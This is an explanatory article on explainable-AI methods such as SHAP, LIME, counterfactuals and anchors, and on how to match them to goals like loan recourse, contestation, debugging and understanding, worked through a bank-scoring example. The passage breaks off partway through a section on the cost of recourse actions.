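# Matching explanation methods to goals in explainable AI: recourse, contestation, debugging and understanding

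## What do explanation methods produce, and what are they used for?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models intelligible to people. Lenders, employers, hospitals and public authorities use such models to score applications, rank candidates and flag risks. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, and their owners often keep them secret. An explanation method takes a model, and usually one of its outputs, and produces something short enough for a person to read: a list of numbers, a sentence about what would have to change for the output to be different, a rule, or a simpler model.

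An accurate explanation can still be the wrong kind for the person who receives it, because people use explanations for different purposes. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to do before applying again, or may suspect a mistake and want the decision reversed. An engineer at the bank may be looking for a fault in the model, while an auditor may want to know how it treats applicants in general.

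### A model, a score and a refusal

A machine-learning model computes an output from a set of inputs, or features. In lending, the features might be an applicant's income, debts and address, and the output is usually a number, such as the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The decision-maker (the organisation that uses the model and is responsible for the decision) then applies a rule to that number. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) insist on distinguishing the model's prediction from the decision. A lender may accept a fairly risky applicant at a high interest rate, for example, and some systems combine the outputs of several models before they reach a decision.

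Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula:

score = income − 2 × debt − 10 × district

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. District is 1 for applicants who live in a particular part of town and 0 for everyone else. The bank approves any application that scores 20 or more. Ana earns €30,000, owes €5,000 and lives in the district, so her score is 30 − 10 − 10 = 10, and the bank refuses her. Ana is the decision subject, the person the automated decision is about.

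The best explanation of a model as simple as the bank's formula is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). But Ana cannot see the formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list the usual obstacles to disclosure: a bank may treat its model as a trade secret, worry about the privacy of other people whose data it holds, and fear that applicants who know the formula will game it. Disclosure might also achieve little when the model is complex. A small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained on three input features had 941 weights, and the large networks of the time had more than ten million parameters.

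Most explanation methods therefore treat the model as a black box, using only the inputs submitted to it and the outputs it returns. This example shows the bank's formula so that the reader can check by hand what each method returns for Ana.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known method, SHAP, in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. SHAP applies this rule to a model's features, dividing among them the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output.

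The calculation starts from the expected score of an applicant about whom nothing is known. If the bank's average applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 5 and a district value of 0.2, meaning that one applicant in five lives in the district, the average score is 40 − 10 − 2 = 28. The calculation then adds Ana's features one at a time. Her income is 30, which lowers the expected score to 18. Her debt is 5, the same as the average, so the expected score stays at 18. Her district value is 1, which lowers the score to 10, the output the bank computed. The attributions are these changes in the score: −10 for income, 0 for debt and −8 for district.

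In many models the size of a step depends on the order in which the features come. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left(f_x(B_R\cup\{i\})-f_x(B_R)\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, and $R$ ranges over all $M!$ orders of revealing them. $B_R$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in the order $R$, and $f_x(B_R)$ is the expected output given only the person's values for those features. Each bracket is feature $i$'s step in one order. For a linear model with independent features, every order gives the same steps, and the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the person's distance from the average, $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$. Ana's income attribution is therefore 1 × (30 − 40), and her district attribution is −10 × (1 − 0.2).

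The attributions can depend on the assumption that district and income are independent. If people in the district tended to earn less, district would carry information about income, and the attributions could differ even though the bank's formula had not changed.

Lundberg and Lee chose the Shapley value because of a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. Local accuracy requires that the attributions, added to the average output, equal the model's output for the person. Missingness requires that a missing feature receive zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. Computing Shapley values exactly requires an expected output for every subset of the features. Three features have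 8 subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, so practical versions of SHAP use a sample of them.

### Local surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one. LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) put forward in *Why Should I Trust You?*, builds one that only has to be right in the neighbourhood of a single case. It generates many altered versions of the case, runs each through the original model, gives more weight to the versions that lie closer to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. In general form, the explanation of a case $x$ is

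$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $G$ is a family of simple models, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features with a non-zero weight. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the surrogate strays from the original:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\left(f(z)-g(z')\right)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

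The function $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. In the original version, $z'$ records only which words of a text or patches of an image are present. For a loan application, it is more natural to fit the surrogate to the feature values themselves. Fitted this way without a penalty, the surrogate for Ana's case reproduces the bank's formula exactly, with coefficients 1, −2 and −10.

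These coefficients are rates, so each extra thousand euros of debt lowers any applicant's score by two points. SHAP's numbers measure how many points Ana gained or lost on each feature compared with the average applicant. At least for this linear model, multiplying each coefficient by the difference between Ana's value and the average gives the SHAP numbers. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression on present and absent components yields exactly the Shapley values if you drop the complexity penalty and replace the distance weighting with their own formula.

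The perfect copy in the example isn't possible where a model's output curves. There, the best straight line depends on the width of the neighbourhood, and Wachter and colleagues drew a one-variable case in which narrow and wide neighbourhoods give lines with opposite slopes. They compare the problem to a driver asking the way north. Pointing north is good advice for the next hundred metres but not for a journey to another city, where the right road may begin by going south. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes, and a local surrogate can be faithful over one range but misleading over another. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that LIME report how well its line fits the sampled points.

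### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the model's output to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. This explanation gives one fact about how the decision depends on the applicant's circumstances, but does not describe the inside of the model.

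Ana needs ten more points. An income of 40 would supply them, and so would a debt of 0 or a district value of 0, each with everything else unchanged. Combinations work too, for instance an income of 34 with a debt of 2. Since there are endlessly many of these, a method needs some way of choosing, and Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\left(f_w(x')-y'\right)^2+d(x,x')$$

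The model's weights $w$ stay fixed while the search varies the input $x'$. The first term penalises outputs that miss the target $y'$ (20, in Ana's case) and the second penalises distance from the real application $x$. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Starting from different random points can yield different counterfactuals.

Much then hangs on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature normally varies among people:

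$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values of feature $k$ and the median value. A sum of this kind tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to read. If the deviation is 10 for income and 2 for debt, then raising Ana's income by 10 is a change of size 1 and clearing her debt is a change of size 2.5, so the search returns the income counterfactual. If the deviation for debt is also 10, clearing her debt is a change of only 0.5, and the search returns the debt counterfactual. The formula fails for district because four applicants in five have the value 0, which makes the deviation zero. Someone at the bank has to decide by hand how large a change to count a different address as.

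This sensitivity also appears in real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. For one student slightly above the mean, with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, they used two distance measures to find the nearest input that would give an exactly average prediction. Plain Euclidean distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4, while the weighted distance left the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34.

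### Why debt scores zero and still decides the case

| | Income | Debt | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's application | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Average applicant | 40 | 5 | 0.2 |
| SHAP attribution, in points | −10 | 0 | −8 |
| Local surrogate, points per unit | 1 | −2 | −10 |
| Value that alone brings the score to 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP gives debt an attribution of zero, even though clearing the debt reverses the decision. A reader who saw only the attribution could easily conclude that debt had nothing to do with the refusal and that Ana can ignore it.

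Both results are correct. SHAP compares Ana with the average applicant, and since she owes exactly the average amount, her debt explains none of the difference between them. The counterfactual compares her with a version of herself who owes nothing. The methods differ in both their point of comparison and the output they explain. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) notes that SHAP values add up to the gap between a person's score and the average score. For Ana that gap is 18 points, while the gap she has to close, up to the bank's threshold, is 10 points. SHAP in its usual form explains the model's numerical output, while counterfactual methods explain the resulting decision. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) starts from this contrast.

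Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that attributing the decision instead of the score would not be enough to fix the mismatch, and Ana's case supports them. We can start with the average applicant, who is approved, and swap in Ana's values one by one, recording only whether the bank approves or refuses. Ana's income alone lowers the score to 18, a refusal. Her district alone lowers it to exactly 20, still an approval, and her debt changes nothing. Whatever the order, the approval becomes a refusal when her income is swapped in, so income gets all the credit. Yet changing either her district or her debt could reverse the refusal on its own. In an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a lender tells a customer that income and loan amount were the most important features in a refusal. The customer cannot tell from this whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would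 have to change, or whether even changing both would fall short.

Different counterfactual methods can also give different explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation as a set of inputs whose change reverses the decision, where changing only some of them would not. They propose to "change" an input by removing the evidence it supplies, for example by replacing it with a typical value. If the typical values are the average income, the average debt and district 0, the explanation for Ana consists of income and district. Debt is left out because her debt of 5 is already the average. This method identifies what is unusual about Ana that counted against her. The search in Wachter and colleagues can move a feature to any value, so it can find routes to approval that are unrelated to what is unusual about her.

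### Rules, and explanations of the whole model

SHAP values, LIME's surrogates and counterfactuals are all local explanations: they concern one case. So are Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) describe in *Anchors*. An anchor is an if-then rule that holds for the case at hand and is enough, nearly always, to fix the model's output whatever the other features are. Formally, a rule $A$ that is true of $x$ is an anchor if

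$$E_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right]\ge\tau$$

which says that among altered cases $z$ that still satisfy the rule, the model gives the same answer as for $x$ at least a share $\tau$ of the time. The authors set $\tau$ to 0.95. Among rules that pass, the method prefers the one with the widest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most cases. An anchor for Ana could be "income at most 30 and district 1: refuse". The only exception is an applicant with an income of exactly 30 and no debt at all. The rule makes it plain which other applicants it covers, something that a list of weights leaves open. It offers no advice on how to obtain a loan.

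A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all cases. It usually takes the form of a global surrogate, often a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented an early method, TREPAN, which queries a trained neural network and builds a tree from the answers. On four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on between 86 and 96 per cent of test cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani's *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) refined the approach by generating new inputs for the branches where data run short. Both groups measure success by the tree's agreement with the model, whether or not the model is correct.

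A surrogate can agree closely with a model on average and still be wrong in a particular case. For example, a tree that imitates the bank's model might refuse applicants in the district with an income below 40 and applicants elsewhere with an income below 30. This tree matches the bank's model for everyone with a debt of 5. But if Ana cleared her debt, the tree would predict a refusal, while the bank's model would approve her. Ribeiro and colleagues object to global surrogates because users cannot see where the imitation stops being faithful, and so draw wrong conclusions.

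### Four reasons to want an explanation

Recourse is a decision subject's ability to obtain a better future decision by changing something they can change. Contestation means demanding that a past decision be reviewed, corrected or reversed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the two by whether the person hopes to change a future decision or a past one. The same explanation can serve both purposes. Suppose Ana is told that she would have received the loan if she had no debt. She may accept the decision and start paying off the €5,000 so that she can get a loan next spring. Or the explanation may help her find grounds for a challenge, if she remembers that she repaid the debt in January and asks the bank to correct its records.

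Debugging means finding and repairing faults in a model, its data or its training, and is mostly done by developers. An engineer at the bank needs to check the weight of −10 on district, which might reflect a real pattern in repayments or a mistake in the training data. Advice on how Ana could reach 20 points is of little use for this. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish explanations of how a model used its features from explanations of how training produced the model. They found that research until then had largely neglected the second kind, although someone tracing a fault often needs it. They also warn that an explanation constructed after the fact by an outside method may fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault.

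Understanding here means correctly grasping how a model behaves, which a person shows by predicting what it would do in new cases. A loan officer who works with the bank's scores every day needs this understanding, and so does an auditor. Ana may want it too, though she can repay a debt or dispute a record without it. Huang and Grote add a related purpose, justification, which concerns whether using a model at all is defensible for everyone it is applied to. They assign that work mainly to experts and to the decision-maker, who must show, among other things, that the model is reliable over its whole track record.

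Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, classify the people who need explanations rather than the purposes explanations serve. Developers analyse and improve models; operators, such as bankers and doctors, use model outputs to support decisions; validators check fairness and compliance; and subjects want to understand or contest what happened to them. The paper recommends surrogate methods, in which it includes SHAP, for developers and validators, and counterfactuals for operators, validators and subjects. These recommendations are a design proposal illustrated with an imagined case, and are not based on measurements of how well each group does with each method.

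A user's goal may not fully determine which explanation method suits it. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Why these Explanations?*, classify explanations by the question a user asks the system, such as why, why not, how to, or what if. They report that people with the same goal chose different questions. To learn how a mobile app would behave in a new situation, some users asked what would happen if the situation arose, while others created the situation and then asked why the app had responded as it did.

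Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for three purposes: to help people understand why they received a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change for a better result in future. They argued that decision-makers should supply these explanations on request, for favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, because a counterfactual discloses so little of the model that most objections to transparency are no longer persuasive. Huang and Grote say that, since that paper, counterfactuals have been the standard way to help decision subjects make sense of algorithmic decisions and change future ones.

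The proposal takes the standpoint of the decision subject and does not address debugging. It treats understanding as knowing some of the reasons for one decision. It acknowledges that counterfactuals may not be enough for someone who needs to know how a system works, and that they do not provide the statistical evidence needed to test for racial bias. It also acknowledges that one counterfactual may be too few, and recommends giving people several that differ from one another. For example, if a bank truthfully told Ana only that it would have approved her at a different address, she would not learn that repaying €5,000 would have had the same effect.

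## How can one measure whether an explanation serves its purpose?

Whether an explanation is judged good depends on how it is tested. Some researchers check for qualities that seem desirable for any purpose, such as faithfulness to the model. Others give people an explanation and a task, and measure whether they do the task better than people without the explanation.

### General properties

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang et al., 2022) collects the qualities that researchers look for in explanations. Besides faithfulness, these include stability (similar cases get similar explanations), completeness (the explanation covers everything the model uses) and compactness (it contains only what the reader needs). A program can estimate these at least roughly without human participants. Other qualities, such as whether an explanation is easy to understand or fits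 what the reader already believes, depend on the reader and usually have to be measured with questionnaires or user tests.

These qualities can conflict. If a street marks the edge of the district, the bank's formula gives scores ten points apart to two otherwise identical applicants who live on opposite sides of it. Faithful explanations of those scores must also differ, which makes them less stable. Completeness also conflicts with compactness. Liao and colleagues suggest that an engineer looking for faults may insist on faithfulness, while a layperson using a decision aid may give up some of it for brevity. Nobody can settle such a trade-off without knowing what the explanation is for. User ratings also depend on the purpose, and Liao and colleagues criticise studies that ask participants which explanation is "better" without giving them a purpose to judge by.

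Measuring how people actually use explanations is expensive. A widely cited scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which Liao and colleagues build on, ranks evaluations by cost and realism, from real people doing the real task, to real people doing a simplified task, to formal measures with no people. A common simplified task is to predict the model's output from the explanation. But a loan officer who relies on the model needs to notice when it is likely to be wrong, and someone could do well at the prediction task without noticing this.

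### Stating the purpose

To judge whether the method that produces an explanation (the instrument) serves its purpose, one must first specify what the explanation is about (the topic), who receives it (the stakeholder) and what they want it for (the goal). In Ana's case, the topic might be how the bank's output depends on her inputs, the stakeholder an applicant with no technical training, and the goal a better decision next year. A counterfactual is then a plausible instrument. If Ana is also curious about machine learning and asks how the model works inside, a counterfactual no longer suits her, although she is the same stakeholder.

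An explanation can fail in two ways. The recipient may not understand it, as when someone who has never seen a linear model receives a table of LIME coefficients. Or they may understand it, but it may not serve their goal. For example, Ana may understand that an income of 40 would have been enough but have no way to earn that much. A comprehension quiz would detect only the first kind of failure.

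### An algorithm in place of the user

Since experiments with people are slow and costly, most of them compare only a few explanation methods, often the best-known ones. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to screen methods before testing them with people. Researchers write down the question a user would have to answer, with the correct answer for many cases. They then train a machine-learning model, the agent, to answer it from the same information the user would see, including the explanation. The agent's accuracy on new cases measures how much the explanation helps to answer that question.

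In one of their tasks, the question was whether a model's output would rise if a given feature rose. In another, it was whether the training data contained a particular fault: the ages of a tenth of the high earners had been replaced with the average age, 38. Chen and colleagues also put both questions to people recruited online, twenty for each type of explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the agent's figures taken from its largest setting. GAM stands for generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and so serves as its own explanation.

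| Explanation | Direction of change: agent | Direction of change: people | Data fault: agent | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

LIME did much better than SHAP on the first task and much worse on the second, so neither method is better overall. Ana's case shows why SHAP does badly on the first. SHAP gives her income an attribution of −10 because she earns less than average, yet a higher income would raise her score. LIME's coefficient for income is 1, and the positive sign directly shows the direction of that effect.

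Success on the second task also depended on the number of explanations. With SHAP, the agent found the fault 63 per cent of the time from one case, 84 per cent from ten and almost always from a hundred. An explanation of a single refusal, like the one Ana would receive, would give little help to an engineer looking for this fault.

The agent and the people favoured the same methods, but the agent was much more accurate. The agent's score shows what information an explanation contains, which people may fail to use. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to trust only large differences between methods, and intend the simulation to precede experiments with people. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) also concludes that simulation cannot yet replace such experiments, partly because cognitive biases affect human decisions. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations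 of ML Explanations* (2023) later tested simulated users on fraud detection. The results generally matched those of an earlier experiment with people, which had found no difference between three explanation methods. This match is weak evidence, because the sample was small and could easily have missed a difference.

### How much could an explanation help?

If an explanation raises people's accuracy by three percentage points, that gain could be poor or nearly the best possible, depending on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) uses decision theory to work out which.

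They describe a task by its state, actions, utility and signal. The state is the relevant fact that the decision-maker does not know. The actions are the available choices, and the utility is a score for each action in each state. The signal is everything the decision-maker sees before choosing. For a loan officer at Ana's bank, the state is whether the applicant will repay, and the actions are to approve or refuse. The signal consists of the application, the model's output and any explanation. If the utility is 1 for approving someone who would repay or refusing someone who would not, and 0 otherwise, then average utility is the share of correct decisions.

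The yardstick is an ideal agent who knows how often each signal goes with each state and always picks the best action:

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\mid V=v\right]\right],\qquad R_\varnothing=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\right]$$

$R_V$ is this agent's average utility after seeing the signal $V$, and $R_\varnothing$ is its average utility when it sees nothing about the individual case and has to treat everyone alike. If 60 per cent of applicants repay, approving everyone gives $R_\varnothing=0.6$. Suppose that with the application data, $X$, the ideal agent would decide correctly 80 per cent of the time, so $R_X=0.8$.

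Guo and colleagues then define three quantities. The first is the theoretic value of explanation, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, which is the most that anyone could gain from the details of individual cases. Here it is 0.2, and it is the same for every explanation method. Hullman concludes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that a task where this value is low is a bad test of any method.

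The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people do not already achieve on their own. To find it, the researchers record the decisions, $A^H$, that people make without the explanation, and calculate how well the ideal agent would do if it saw only those decisions. If loan officers are right 70 per cent of the time and the ideal agent can do no better than copy them, $R_{A^H}=0.7$. The human-complementary value is $R_X-R_{A^H}$, which is 0.1 in this example.

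The behavioral value of an explanation is its actual effect, measured by randomly giving the explanation to some people and withholding it from others. If officers with the explanation are right 73 per cent of the time, the behavioral value is 0.03, or 30 per cent of the possible gain.

The behavioral value can exceed the theoretic value when people without the explanation do worse than the 60 per cent they would get by approving everyone. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because simply telling people the repayment rate could have improved their decisions. Another common mistake, according to Hullman, is to give participants one scoring rule, or none, and analyse their choices by another. An officer who believes that only defaults matter will refuse many good applicants and look incompetent when the researcher counts correct decisions.

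For text and images, the ceiling is hard to estimate. No two X-rays are alike, so an ideal agent that knew the data would recognise each one and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the agent on cases held back from the estimate, so the ceiling depends partly on the grouping. In an illustration with chest X-rays and a biopsy decision, they estimate the theoretic value at about 0.12, a quarter of the baseline. LIME and SHAP explanations alone conveyed less about the disease than similar past cases did, and all of them conveyed much less than the full patient data.

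### An ideal agent learns nothing from an explanation

The central theorem of the paper, Proposition 1, states that an explanation $Z$ computed from the features $X$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$ adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has both:

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

The features and the prediction together determine the explanation. If an agent already knows both, seeing the explanation cannot change its beliefs about the state, so its best action stays the same. If the agent has all the model's inputs, the prediction is redundant too, because the inputs determine it.

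Anyone who expects an explanation to help a loan officer therefore assumes that the officer falls short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Some people cannot extract all the relevant information from the features, and an explanation may make it easier to find. Others have the right information but choose badly. An explanation may help them judge when to trust the prediction, because they can compare the features it highlights with their own sense of what matters. Both groups need some knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows nothing about lending or the model's record has no grounds for judging either the prediction or the explanation, and would need to be told how likely the prediction is to be correct.

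The theorem applies less well to Ana. The officer wants to know something about the applicant, namely whether she will repay. Ana wants to know something about the model, and the ideal agent's knowledge does not help her unless she knows which model the bank uses. Suppose she thinks that the bank uses either its real formula or this one, with the same threshold of 20:

score = income − 20 × district

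Both formulas give her a score of 10, so even a perfect reasoner could not tell from her data and score which one applies. If she considers them equally likely, she has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether clearing her debt would get her the loan. The counterfactual "you would have been approved with no debt" rules out the second formula, which raises her chance to 100%.

This does not contradict the proposition, which treats the explanation as a function of the features and the prediction alone. That is correct for a fixed, known model. But methods such as LIME and counterfactual search also query the model at other inputs, and when the model is unknown, its outputs there are new information. Chacha Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) make a related distinction in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Without assumptions about people's intuitions, explanations may improve their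 understanding of the model's boundary between outcomes, but not of the true boundary or of where the model errs. The proposition therefore counts most against explanations for people who use a model to judge the world. Recourse and understanding depend on facts about the model. Contestation also requires knowledge of the world, since Ana can spot a wrong debt figure only because she remembers repaying the debt.

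### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Some participants saw a heatmap that highlighted the words with the largest weights in a linear model, some saw similar reviews as examples, and others saw a heatmap that highlighted words at random.

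In the reanalysis, accuracy rose by 0.10 with the real heatmap, 0.08 with the examples and 0.07 with the random heatmap. On their own, people had extracted only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so they had plenty of room to improve.

The random heatmap contained no information about the model's reasoning, yet it produced most of the real heatmap's gain. The real heatmap's gain was only 0.03 larger, and the 95 per cent intervals overlap (0.07 to 0.13 for the real heatmap, 0.03 to 0.10 for the random one). Perhaps highlighting made people read more carefully, or the appearance of an explanation made them more willing to follow the model. Either would improve accuracy without anyone learning why the model reached its decision. Comparing an explanation with no explanation therefore cannot show that the explanation's content helped. To show that, an experiment needs a placebo, an uninformative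 explanation that looks like the real one.

In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation, including one prepared by experts, changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. People can usually tell whether a review is positive by reading it, and Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no relevant information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They argue that the framework would have predicted this result before the study began. A small pilot without explanations would supply the human decisions needed for such a prediction.

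Guo and colleagues also ran their own audit. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to identify which model had produced a given text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Showing the one or two most important features raised accuracy by 0.00, showing the top three raised it by 0.02, the top four by 0.03 and the top five by 0.04.

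The language model Qwen3-14B replaced human judges in this audit, and it had also written the feature descriptions. The gains show that one language model could make some use of its own descriptions, but human auditors might do better or worse. The theoretic value stopped rising after three features while the judge's accuracy kept improving, which suggests that the judge was not using all the information it had. The proposition also applies less clearly here because the unknown state is which model produced the text, so features taken from inside the model could reveal something that the text does not.

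### Averages over many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers, in which people made decisions or created content with the help of AI. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as studies. Each effect size measures a difference in performance in standard deviations, which makes results from different tasks comparable. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.62 standard deviations when the AI's output came with an explanation (142 effect sizes) and by 0.65 when it did not (228). The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

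This comparison is mostly between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and models. An average close to zero could also hide gains on some tasks, such as spotting deceptive reviews, and losses on others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect such interactions exist but had too few studies to detect them.

The findings for generative AI have since changed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and found larger gains over people working alone when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). They call this analysis exploratory, and they tested many characteristics one at a time without correcting for the number of comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways that improved performance. The analysis left out experiments with simple predictive models, so the result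 has little bearing on explanations of a credit score.

Both meta-analyses study people who do a task with AI assistance, as the loan officer does. They do not measure whether explanations help applicants get a loan next time or win an appeal.

### The case for general properties

Developers of an explanation method often cannot know how people will use it. The same SHAP values may go to an applicant, an auditor or an engineer, and developers cannot test every use in advance. But they can check faithfulness once for a given model and method, without choosing a task.

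Guo and colleagues have a partial answer. When the utility is uncertain, they calculate a signal's value for a range of utilities and take the worst case. Suppose one loan officer considers a wrong approval as bad as a wrong refusal, and another considers it four times as bad. The first should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50 per cent, and the second only those above 80 per cent. A signal that is valuable across all such thresholds is valuable to both. But the unknown state is still whether the applicant will repay, so the calculation does not cover the engineer, who has a different question.

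A false explanation can also get a good task score. Suppose the bank falsely tells Ana that it looks only at debt and approves anyone who owes nothing. If she clears her debt, her score rises to 20 and she gets the loan, so the explanation would get full marks on a test of recourse. But she would not learn that her address had lowered her score by ten points, which she might have wanted to challenge, and the advice would have failed if her income had been 29 instead of 30. The random heatmap also got a good task score, although it would have failed any check of faithfulness.

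Faithfulness alone is not enough either. SHAP's zero for Ana's debt is faithful to the model but would mislead her about what to do. Guo and colleagues go further, arguing that properties like faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. They also object to scoring an explanation only by the answers it contains, which is how Chen and colleagues score it. A warning that the model is unreliable for people who have recently changed jobs does not indicate whether a particular applicant will repay, but it may prompt a loan officer to rely on what the applicant said in the interview.

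Chen and colleagues recommend choosing explanations that are faithful and stable as well as useful for the task. It is most important to rule out a false explanation before measuring how well people perform with it when they will treat it as a statement about the model, as Ana does in an appeal or an engineer does in a repair. User ratings are a poor substitute for this check, because people may prefer an explanation that matches what they already believe, whether or not the model works that way.

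## Which explanations tell a person what to change?

Ana can use an explanation to get a loan only if it identifies something she can change, by an amount she can manage, and the bank then approves her. The counterfactual "with an income of 40" is true but doesn't help her if no employer nearby pays that much, and "at a different address" doesn't help if she cannot move. SHAP values do not show what would happen if one of the features changed. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis, therefore separates two questions a refused applicant might ask: which factors led to the refusal, and which actions would change it.

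### Searching among permitted changes

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat the second question as a search problem. An action $a$ is a list of changes, one for each feature. For a person with features $x$, the search looks for the cheapest action that leads to approval:

$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=+1$$

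The set $A(x)$ contains only the actions open to that person. Nobody can choose their age, so the only permitted change to age is zero. A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards they hold must be a whole number. A feature is actionable if the set allows a nonzero change to it.

Suppose Ana cannot move and can raise her income by at most 4. She then cannot raise it to 40, but she can still clear her debt, or earn 34 and bring the debt down to 2. Ben, another applicant in the district, earns 25 and owes nothing. His score is 15, and with the same limits he can raise it only to 19. The bank would approve him at a different address, so a counterfactual exists, but he cannot act on it.

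For linear models, Ustun and colleagues search with an integer-programming solver, which handles problems where some quantities take only whole values. In their experiments, the solver took at most a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that none existed. When an ordinary counterfactual search finds no usable change, one may still exist.

The proof depends on the limits someone entered. If Ben could raise his income by 5 instead of 4, he would get the loan. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that a finding of "no recourse" is hard to dispute. But some people will then be counted as having recourse that they can't realistically use, such as a person who would need to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million.

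They also used the search to audit models trained on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. A training setting that controls how many features a model uses had little effect on accuracy, but at its higher values some people lost recourse, and the median difficulty of recourse for the rest nearly doubled. They traced the lost recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. No explanation could have helped those customers, but the lender could have replaced the feature with one that recorded only recent defaults.

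### What a change costs

Where several actions would work, the cost function decides which one the person hears about. Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles, so that features with different units become comparable. One of their functions takes the largest shift that an action requires in any feature:

$$\mathrm{cost}(a;x)=\max_j\left|Q_j(x_j+a_j)-Q_j(x_j)\right|$$

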